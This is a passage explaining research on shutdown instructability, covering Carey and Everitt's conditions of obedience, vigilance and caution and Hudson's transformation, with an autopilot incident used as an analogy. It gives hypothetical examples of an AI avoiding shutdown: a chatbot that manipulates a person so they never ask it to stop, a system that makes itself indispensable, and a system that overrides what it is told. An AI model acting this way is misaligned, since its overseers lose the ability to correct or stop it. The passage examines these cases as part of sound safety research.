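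Dropping a condition gives the system a way to avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that maximizes the time a person spends talking to it. Without the vigilance condition, the chatbot could obey every shutdown request while manipulating the person into never making one. Without the caution condition, a system could make itself so indispensable that even a well-informed person would not dare to switch it off.

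A system can be shutdown instructable even if its supervisor raises false alarms. A person who requests a shutdown every time counts as vigilant, and an obedient system stops even when the request is a mistake. Unnecessary stops make the system less useful, but caution keeps it from doing harm on average. A supervisor who misses needed corrections is not vigilant, so the same robot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive technician but not with a distracted one.

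Carey and Everitt also consider a system that works out what the person wants and shuts down whenever it should, but may ignore what the person says. Such a system can produce good outcomes, but the person does not control it. If the person came to care about being obeyed for its own sake, the system might still ignore them.

They propose an algorithm that performs a task as well as possible within the three conditions. But vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person, and designers who could specify that exactly would have little need for corrections. In practice, designers would have to approximate the conditions, for example by training the system to explain the consequences of its plans and to prefer actions that people can reverse.

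Hudson's transformation aims to provide obedience, and leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal. It therefore needs a channel that the agent can recognize, but assumes nothing about the judgment of the person using it. Shutdown instructability treats the request as given, but needs a person who understands enough to make it in time.

The autopilot on China Airlines Flight 140 was obedient, since its disconnect button always worked. But it did not ensure vigilance, because it did not alert the pilots that the stabilizer was moving. By the time they disconnected it, the aircraft was so far out of trim that switching off the autopilot did not count as cautious.
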